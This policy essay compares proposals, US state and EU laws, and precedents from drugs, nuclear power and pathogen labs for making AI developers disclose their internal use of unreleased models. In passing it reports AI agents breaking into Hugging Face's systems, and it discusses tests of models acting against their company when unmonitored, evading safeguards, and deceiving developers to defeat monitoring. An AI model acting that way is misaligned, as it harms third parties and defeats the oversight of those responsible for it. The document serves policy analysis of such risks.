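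The governance questions cover forbidden uses, rules for staff, who has access to the models, which behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, and how often it revises these policies. The answers on access would help outsiders judge whether a few people control a powerful system that nobody else can use. But a company might examine itself less closely to avoid having to disclose what it finds, or cite a rival's weaker rules to justify its own.

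Charnock and colleagues would start with four of the fifteen questions, which they think are useful and cheap to answer:

- which behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond to them;
- how internal models' capabilities diverge from those of public models;
- what safety mitigations are in place;
- how much of the training pipeline's changes human experts review, and by what methods.

Of these four questions, the one about capabilities matters most for a resilience policy, because defenders elsewhere can use the answer to decide what to prepare for. The other three mainly help outsiders judge how well the company controls its own systems.

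Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They prefer regular reports to a section in a system card because a system card usually appears only with a launch. They leave the definition of a significant change to future work, so for now each company would decide what counts.

### A report that argues for safety

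Delaney and colleagues want the periodic report to include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the internal use is acceptably safe. The developer would have to address misbehaving models and malicious insiders separately, discussing means, motive and opportunity for each.

For a model's means, the evidence includes test scores and measures of its actual contribution to research, such as the share of the company's software tasks it can complete, the computing power used for experiments that AI designed, and staff surveys about productivity. For motive, the developer would report experiments in which a model appears to have a chance to act against the company unmonitored, along with any suspicious behaviour during ordinary work, even if it did no damage. For opportunity, it would describe the model's permissions and the results of tests in which a model tries to get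 past every safeguard. Details about insiders, such as how many people can use versions without safety filters, would go to the regulator in a confidential annex.

The report should also contain the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. This would make it harder for a company to hide a weakness by answering only the convenient questions.

A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than any system the developer has released, for instance because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a change seriously undermines the previous safety case, the developer has 14 days to submit a new one. Otherwise the developer reports every quarter, partly because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system. A routine quarterly report can be short.

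The developer only needs to show that using the model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and tools already available to the public. This avoids attributing to one model a danger that would exist without it, but the standard becomes easier to meet as public models become more dangerous.

The 14-day deadline is the firmest in any of these proposals, but the 14 days start only when the developer judges that it has something to report. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff reportedly mistook an alert for part of a capability test. A company that makes a similar mistake about its safety case will not know that it has to write a report, and outsiders may have to wait for the quarterly report.

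### How far AI research is automated

In September 2026, researchers from universities and rival companies asked governments to find out how much AI research is being done by AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the necessary data exists only inside the companies, because they use the relevant systems internally first. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Greek news outlet Infocom, they took part in a personal capacity. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, and Anthropic did not reply, so the paper does not commit any company to reporting this data.

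Chan and colleagues suggest that companies send standardised reports to governments and outside auditors for three purposes. To estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, governments need to know what slows research down and how companies divide research spending between staff, computing for experiments, and computing to run AI researchers. To detect its onset, they need to know what fraction of research contributions AI produces and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. To judge whether people are still in control, they need to know how companies decide to expand internal use of AI, where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents have occurred.

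The strictest duties would apply to companies whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed some threshold of ability in it. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider independent evaluation of systems before companies deploy them internally, or placing outside assessors in certain companies.

Their policy proposals set no reporting interval, although their own figures suggest that the interval matters a great deal. Anthropic reports that AI completed 1% of its research and development work with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. A company reporting quarterly would have filed only one or two reports during that rise. Chan and colleagues also consider what might happen after full automation, using estimates of how much progress additional research produces. If those estimates held and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten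 times as fast within about a year and a half, and each quarterly report would then cover roughly two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

Those estimates are very uncertain, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of computing power could prevent the acceleration. Better reporting would help settle such questions, so the proposal appeals even to people who doubt that an explosion will happen. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which presents the findings of a workshop on automated AI research, says that better indicators would give a clearer picture, but that an extreme scenario might still be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

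### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project goes much further in Plan A, its July 2026 proposal for managing the arrival of superintelligence. As a METR employee explains in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, "total research transparency" would let everyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run the experiments researchers can run. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, as would customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

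The employee supports the idea because it is hard to get answers from companies. For its 2026 report on risks inside AI companies, METR could only ask questions with an obvious connection to misalignment, so it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

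With full access, outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts matter. Researchers at rival companies, who know best what to look for, could point out a dangerous practice as soon as they saw it. But companies would lose most of the value of their research, and the United States much of its lead over China. The METR employee therefore expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

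Plan A makes the idea somewhat less implausible by combining it with an arms control agreement. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) outlines it, the United States and China would put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Without such an agreement, a government that opened its laboratories would also help every rival and criminal group with enough computing power to reproduce what those laboratories had built.

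### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What triggers a report | What it holds | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's essay | An adverse event or a whistleblower's concern, among other things | Use, risks and failures of AI | Mainly the public | As events occur |
| The Asterisk statement | No defined trigger | Capability trends, safety methods, incidents, audit results | The public | "Regularly" for audits, "quickly" for news |
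| Charnock and colleagues | A significant change in internal use | Answers to fifteen questions | Regulators and trusted outsiders, with a summary for the public | At least every 90 days |
| Delaney and colleagues | A riskier internal system or a failed safety case | A safety case with evidence | Regulators, with a redacted public summary | Within 14 days of the trigger, and at least quarterly |
| Chan and colleagues | No defined trigger; strictest for the leading companies | Measures of automation, progress and oversight | Governments and auditors | No set interval |
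| Total research transparency | None needed | Nearly everything researchers can see | Everyone | Continuously |

Suppose a company filed its most recent report on 1 March. On 1 April its researchers start using a new model that is more capable than any on sale. On 20 April the company finds that the model has doubled its research output, with the same staff and the same computing power for experiments. Nothing has gone wrong, and no customer has access to the model.

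The adverse-event reporting in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay would produce no reports in April. The regulator would learn of the model only through a transparency rule that covered internal use, or from an employee. Under the joint statement, auditors would have tested the model when its training ended and might have noticed a jump in capability, but they could not have measured the doubling, which came later. The company would then have to tell the public at some unspecified time.

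Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, the company would tell the regulator in April if it considered the new model a significant change. Otherwise, the next report would be due on 30 May, 59 days after researchers first used the model. Anthropic took only 42 days to tell the public about Mythos Preview. The report would contain the model's test scores, its share of computing, and how long it works without supervision. None of the fifteen questions covers research output, so the regulator would have to infer the doubling from the other answers.

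Under Delaney and colleagues' scheme, the new model would require an updated safety case by 15 April, before the company knew about the doubling. The discovery on 20 April would be evidence that the model's means had grown, so the company would have to file a second report by 4 May, which would probably include the productivity figures. But the company could argue that its first report had already allowed for such a gain, and wait until the quarterly report in mid-July.

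Chan and colleagues ask for the most relevant numbers, which would show how much of the research AI had produced and whether algorithms were improving faster. These would help the regulator interpret the doubling in experiments, since twice as many might yield few useful results. Whether the regulator received the numbers in April would depend on the schedule lawmakers chose. With total research transparency, the regulator could follow the experiments from the first day, but nobody would have to tell it that these experiments mattered more than thousands of others.

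The company might instead have doubled its output by running many more copies of a model it already sold. That model might fall outside Delaney and colleagues' scope, which depends on how an internal system compares with released ones. Charnock and colleagues would cover the expansion as a change in use, and Chan and colleagues' indicators would detect the increase in output because they measure the research as a whole. A law could combine these indicators with the 14-day deadline, requiring a report whenever research output rose by a set amount, whichever model caused the rise. Legislators would have to choose that amount and how to measure it before any company reached it.

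## What the law requires on unreleased models

Three American states have passed laws that cover a developer's internal use of its own models. California's has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages over 2027 and 2028. Congress had passed no comparable law by mid-September 2026. The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal use, but nobody has tested the key provisions.

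### Who has to report

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Since training is enough, a company can come under these laws without ever selling the model.

The main duties on internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold covers a company that sells one model and keeps a better one in-house, but it may miss a laboratory funded by investors. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligent system, could spend billions on training and still not count as large. New York originally defined large developers by their computing,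 but an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

All three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for evaluation. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that stays in-house. For such a model, the laws rely on a published framework, confidential risk summaries, and incident reports.

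The framework and the summaries concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The list does not include faster AI research or a company's growing economic or political power. A company whose internal model doubled its research output would have to mention this only if its assessment linked the gain to one of the listed dangers.

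### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. For unreleased models, the framework has to describe how the developer

- reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to use a model "extensively" in-house;
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and staff;
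- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The public can therefore read about the company's methods, but the framework need not reveal which models its staff are using.

Every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. SB 53 does not require the summary to name a model, give its test scores or state when staff began to use it. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, but it would break the law if its own framework had promised one.

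A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The office's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

Few of the incidents of 2026 would clearly meet the definition. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the developer would have to report the break-in only if someone was killed or injured, the harm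 was catastrophic, or the agent had deceived its developer in that way.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The redaction clause does not mention the confidential summaries, but developers can still leave details out of them.

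The legislature exempted the summaries from California's public records law and limited access to officials with a specific need to know, explaining that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. SB 53 expressly lets officials share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention sharing the summaries. An official who learned from a summary that a model was unusually good at hacking would have no express authority under SB 53 to warn software companies or water utilities. This is a serious weakness for a resilience policy, because the warning may never reach the people who have to prepare.

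A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty also applies to materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

The public will learn little from published documents about how well developers comply. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, but it doesn't have to report on the summaries of internal use. Outsiders can check whether a developer has published a framework, but SB 53 gives them no way to check whether it has filed its summaries.

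### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law on frameworks and redactions but gives officials more power.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contact people, but it need not list the company's models.

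Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger could matter when staff misread the evidence, as OpenAI's reportedly did before the attack on Hugging Face. A company that had the necessary facts could miss the deadline before it recognized that anything was wrong.

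New York's office may also pass summaries of internal-use risk to other parts of government. It can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask for model names or test scores without new legislation. But the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster.

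Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. In the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the audit covers the section that contains both the framework and the summaries of internal-use risk, so an auditor could compare a summary with the documents behind it. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its model is safe. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and may redact both the public version and the state's copy.

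The audit and framework requirements start in January 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The Senate's text sets no later start date for the summaries, so developers apparently have to file them from 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
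| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Schedule for summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or another schedule the agency accepts |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
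| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The European Union

Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a product enters the market, but the Act also covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", including for its own use. Kwon and Casper infer that a company using an AI system internally in the EU can come under the Act.

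A developer might invoke the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption describes work that comes before any kind of deployment, so it may not protect a system that staff already rely on. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but in their view this does not extend to AI that speeds up the development of commercial models.

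General-purpose models are a harder case, because for them the Act refers only to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the recital makes an exception for a developer that uses its own model in purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could claim this exception for its research, and the European Commission could answer that research on the next commercial model is essential to a product.

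The Commission's earliest warning under the Act is a notice about computing power. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold or the provider learns that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. But a company that never intended to offer its model in the EU could argue that the duty did not apply.

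Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life and to update their assessment when the model's capabilities change materially. The detailed results go into a Model Report, which is due only when the model goes on the market. Before then, according to Kwon and Casper, the Commission mostly receives a general description of the company's procedures. Signatories also have to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model. Unlike in California, they might have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, provided the model is within the Code's scope.

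The Code lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the maximum fine is far larger than any of the American states can impose.

### Federal law in the United States

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not they released them. Companies had to report planned and current training, who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another order, which set up a voluntary government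 review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins.

A June 2026 House bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Under such a rule, a developer could have to report a capability before it caused any incident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a broader bill whose stated purpose is federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with support from both parties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations.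 On 17 September, it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House could vote in December if its leaders combined the bill with others.

The bill comes from a larger draft that would also override state laws on how companies build AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. The override would cover what developers do before deployment, so the states could lose their summaries of internal use. If they did, officials would know less about unreleased models than they do now unless Congress wrote an equivalent duty into federal law.

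Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but argued that officials should be able to press companies to fix gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

#### Securities law

A stock-market listing, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, adds duties meant to protect investors. A company listed in the United States must describe the material risks to its business and must not mislead investors. Once it judges a cybersecurity incident to be material, it normally has four business days to report it. The theft of an unreleased model's weights could qualify, since they may be among the company's most valuable property. An attack by the company's agents on someone else is less likely to qualify, because the rule concerns the company's own information systems.

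None of this creates a general duty to announce a new capability. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, but an omission can if it makes something the company did say misleading. If a company told investors that its products contained its best technology, it might have to correct that statement once it had a much better model in-house. But the company could describe the model's importance to its business without mentioning that the model could attack a power grid.

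### One unreleased model under each law

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January 2027, using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 1 February, its staff in California, New York and Illinois use the model for AI research, and the company never sells it. An assessment in February finds that the model is much better at hacking than anything on sale, but that the company's safeguards keep the catastrophic risk low. The company files its summaries on the last day of each quarter, and no incident occurs.

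| Who | What they would know by 1 June 2027 |
|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the February assessment, perhaps without the model's name or scores |
| New York's office | The same, plus the company's main owners and contacts |
| Illinois's agency | The same as New York's office, with no audit until 2028 |
| European Commission | Probably nothing if nobody uses the model in the EU |
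| US federal government | Nothing that federal law requires, though New York could pass on its summary |
| Investors, if the company is listed | Nothing specific, unless silence made another statement misleading |
| The public, including most defenders | The company's general safety framework |

The states would receive the summary on 31 March, 58 days after staff began using the model. Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview sooner than that, though no law set the date. If staff had started on 1 April, the first summary would have been due on 30 June, so on 1 June none of the authorities would have known the model was in use.

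Even the earlier date may not end the delay in informing those who need to respond. The February assessment contains information that software companies could use to prepare, but the summary goes to a few state officials under strict confidentiality. New York allows its officials to share the summary with other government bodies, which might then issue a warning, but California has no comparable provision. Under the 2023 order, the federal government would have learned about the model during training, though it too would have had to decide whom to warn.

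### Gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared the American and European rules as they stood in January 2026, before New York's amendment and the Illinois law. They found three weaknesses in how these rules treat internal deployment.

California and New York require developers to review risks when they decide to use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither state defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of work or how much the company relies on the results. A model can also go from an occasional experiment to an everyday tool without anyone making a decision that would prompt a review.

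The rules also rely on assessments made at particular times, but an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts throughout February, adding new tools and training it on company data. By March it may have very different capabilities, even though the company considered each change too small to report. The European Code's requirement to reassess after material changes is meant to address this, but the developer still judges what is material.

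Regulators also lack the information they need to find unreleased models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which companies had relevant models. The bill would also ban deployment without compliance, which would have no effect on a company that never released its model. New York's register lists companies that officials could ask, but not the systems those companies run. Casper and his co-authors had earlier proposed a register that would list individual systems.

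Kwon and Casper propose, among other remedies, basing duties on what a system does. A duty could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria match the danger fairly well, but regulators would depend on the company to say when it had met them. A limit on the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless system that runs constantly and miss a dangerous one that runs rarely.

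Officials could also require the test data behind each summary and a procedure for passing on alarming results. In the case of the hypothetical hacking model, the states would then have its scores and a reason to alert someone. Kwon and Casper add that a regulator needs secure systems to store such data and staff who can interpret it.

Stronger penalties might make companies more likely to fulfill these duties. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, a ban on releasing new products until internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what their systems can do. The ban would put little pressure on a laboratory that sells nothing. These penalties also require someone to discover the violation, and if the model never leaves the company, that person may have to be an employee.

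## Disclosure before sale in drugs, nuclear power and pathogen research

American drug companies, reactor operators and pathogen laboratories must tell the authorities about dangerous work long before they have anything to sell, and some never sell anything. These rules are the closest precedents for disclosure about unreleased AI models.

Stix and colleagues reviewed seven industries that handle dangerous new products, including pesticides and experimental aircraft. In most of the cases they describe, a company must argue that its use of a new product is safe and get the government's permission before that use begins. The permission limits what the company may do. For example, a manufacturer may fly an experimental aircraft only in an agreed area, and not over a densely populated one. They chose their main examples partly because a regulator already oversees early use, so the review is evidence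 that such oversight can work but doesn't show that every dangerous industry has it.

The example of new chemicals is also weaker than it looks, because a company that makes small quantities of a new substance purely for research does not have to notify the Environmental Protection Agency. It only has to review the health information it already has and warn people who may come into contact with the substance. Drugs, nuclear power and pathogens have stricter rules and longer records.

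### Drug trials

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains the results of animal tests, a description of how the company makes the drug, and the trial plan. The company then waits 30 days. If the FDA finds a serious problem, it can put the trial on hold until the company resolves it. If the FDA does not object, the trial may begin, so the agency cannot block research just by failing to answer.

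The duty to disclose starts with the first human dose, even if the drug is never sold. Trials then usually grow in steps, from a few dozen volunteers to thousands of patients, so that researchers can find the most common dangers while few people are taking the drug.

During a trial, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) must report suspected adverse reactions. The FDA allows at most 15 calendar days if a reaction is both serious and unexpected, or if animal results suggest a significant risk to people. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has seven days from first receiving the information, according to *The Must-Haves of FDA and Common Rule Reporting Requirements*, a guide from Advarra, a company that reviews the ethics of trials. The sponsor must also notify doctors who are giving the drug to patients elsewhere. The warning therefore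 reaches people who can act on it immediately, whereas the summaries that AI companies file in California may never reach such people.

The eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the online text of the regulation, defines an adverse event as any "untoward medical occurrence" associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". A doctor must report a serious event to the sponsor even if the drug doesn't seem to have caused it, and the sponsor then judges whether to suspect the drug. OpenAI had no such rule for the German wiki episode, which its staff did not class as a security incident.

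The FDA normally keeps even the existence of an application secret unless the sponsor has made it public. Rivals learn nothing from the filing, so the sponsor has less reason to leave things out. The public relies on a separate register, ClinicalTrials.gov, where sponsors must enter most trials within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must also post a summary of the results, generally within a year of collecting the final data on the main outcome. Both duties are weaker for the newest drugs, because the earliest-stage trials are exempt from registration and sponsors can delay posting results for a drug that is not yet on the market.

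Compliance with the public part has been poor. A 2020 University of Oxford study in *The Lancet* found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had met the deadline and only 64% had posted results at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had never imposed one. Medical journals had more success with registration. In 2005, leading journals stopped publishing trials that had not been registered at the start, and the number of registered trials rose by 73% in five months. Researchers wanted to publish, and the journals could reject unregistered trials without going to court.

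Sponsors probably comply with the first filing much better than with the results register, because they need the FDA's approval to sell a drug and cannot get it with data from an illegal trial. An AI company that never intends to release a model will not need a later approval, so a law that copied the filing without adding some other source of pressure might have a compliance rate as low as the register's.

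Prompt reporting also depends on someone recognising the harm. In 1993, five of the fifteen patients in a trial at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) died after taking fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. The FDA later concluded that the drug had probably also contributed to deaths in earlier trials, which doctors had attributed to the patients' illnesses. OpenAI's staff reportedly misread the alert of 27 June 2026 in a similar way.

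The 30-day wait would be a large change for AI companies. If Anthropic had filed an application for Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the day its staff got access, they would have had to wait until 26 March to start using it. A regulator would have known about the model 42 days before the public did. Unlike a drug, though, a model could change through further training while its application was pending, so the regulator might approve a version that no longer existed.

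### Nuclear power

A nuclear operator has to disclose its plans even earlier, before there is anything to test. Stix and colleagues explain that before it starts to build, it needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which requires a preliminary safety analysis. Before it runs the reactor, it needs an operating licence, which requires a final analysis of the whole facility and a physical security plan. A company can also apply for the permit and the licence at the same time.

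Test reactors, which companies and universities use for research on new designs, go through largely the same licensing process although they sell no electricity. If a facility does both research and business, the NRC requires a commercial licence when more than half of the annual cost of owning and running it goes to commercial purposes other than research, and a research licence otherwise. In both cases, it cannot operate without a licence. A similar AI law would apply to Safe Superintelligence as well as to a company with millions of customers.

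Operators of power reactors must telephone the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many lesser events, such as an unplanned automatic shutdown. They must also send a written report within 60 days. The NRC publishes most of these notices but withholds security details. Operators can meet the telephone deadlines because staff watch the control room day and night and the NRC has listed in advance the events that must be reported, so nobody has to debate whether a shutdown counts.

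Since the late 1970s the NRC has also stationed its own inspectors at commercial plants. These resident inspectors walk around the plant, read its logs and question its staff, so they do not have to wait for the operator to decide that something is worth reporting. Their nearest counterparts in AI are embedded evaluators.

The industry is a third source of information. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the fault after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was undamaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built the reactor urged his employer to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach them. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the same company had built the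 reactor. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

The NRC knew about the first event, so disclosure to a regulator was not enough. After the accident the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each member. It circulates the lessons to all members but keeps the reports on individual plants confidential so that staff will speak openly. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily.

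Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, and no American power reactor has melted down since. Better equipment and stricter rules also contributed, so the improvement does not show how much peer review helped.

The inspectors' worst failure also happened at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole the size of a football beside the nozzle. Over several years, leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick to hold back the high-pressure water inside.

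Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. They knew that rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of air monitors near the reactor, but they did not recognise what this meant. People could examine the lid properly only when the reactor was shut down, because it was inside the containment building. The US General Accounting Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant's condition.

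In autumn 2001 the NRC was worried about cracked nozzles in reactors of this type, and its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of the year. The operator argued for a later date, partly by making misleading claims about its past inspections, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The operator later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Permanent access therefore let the NRC see signs of a problem, but it still depended on the operator for the facts about the lid.

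Peer review may be the hardest part to transfer to AI. In 1979 most American nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another plant was not working for a competitor. The operators also knew that another meltdown anywhere could close them all. AI companies compete directly for customers and staff, although a serious accident at one could bring restrictions on the rest. Nuclear licensing rules may also change soon, because President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations within 18 months.

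### Pathogen research

Research on dangerous pathogens is the closest of the three to research on unreleased AI, because the danger arises inside a laboratory that may never make a product, and a virus that escapes can spread by copying itself. The United States regulates this research by the organism a laboratory keeps and by the experiment it plans to do.

#### Listed agents

American laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before they possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria or ricin. They submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people had approval. Possession alone triggers the duty to register, so even a private company with no customers and no public funding has to comply.

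A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release as soon as it discovers one. The Federal Select Agent Program's reporting form, *APHIS/CDC Form 3*, counts a worker's exposure as a release even if nothing gets out of the building. The full report is due within seven days, according to the program's *FAQ*. The laboratory must report even if nobody is ill, whereas California's AI law requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model only if it hurts someone.

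The public sees yearly totals but not the laboratories' names or security arrangements, which federal law exempts from public records requests. The Federal Select Agent Program lists no thefts and nine reported losses for 2024. The laboratory recovered the material in one case, and the other eight were record-keeping errors. A government document published by the campaign group Judicial Watch (2022) lists 13 losses and 158 releases for 2020, only one of which made a worker ill.

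A high number of harmless reports is a good sign, because it suggests that laboratories report small failures and do not wait for a disaster. The Federal Select Agent Program says that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with listed agents in a regulated laboratory. This is the programme's own account, and it cannot include exposures that nobody noticed. But inspectors do check laboratories, with 196 inspections in 2024, or about 85 for every 100 registered institutions. In 2025 the programme took an average of 19 working days to issue its final inspection reports. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations, though it referred 14 matters to the FBI.

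A laboratory can still be wrong about what it has. In 2015 a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army laboratory in Utah. Dugway's staff had irradiated the spores to kill them and believed they were shipping dead ones, which were exempt from the rules on live anthrax. They had done so for more than a decade, and almost 200 laboratories had received samples from the batches concerned or from laboratories that Dugway supplied. Nobody fell ill. Dugway was registered and inspected, but a recipient found the error, much as Hugging Face discovered the intrusion by OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents.

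#### Risky experiments

A list of dangerous organisms does not help when a scientist makes a harmless one dangerous. The United States governs such work mainly through conditions on research funding. Institutions with NIH funding must have a biosafety committee that reviews experiments in genetic engineering. They must report significant accidents within 30 days and many exposures immediately, including potential exposures in high-containment laboratories, according to NIH's table of proposed changes (2026). Anyone can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend these rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards and loosen them for low-risk research. The public could comment until 19 October 2026.

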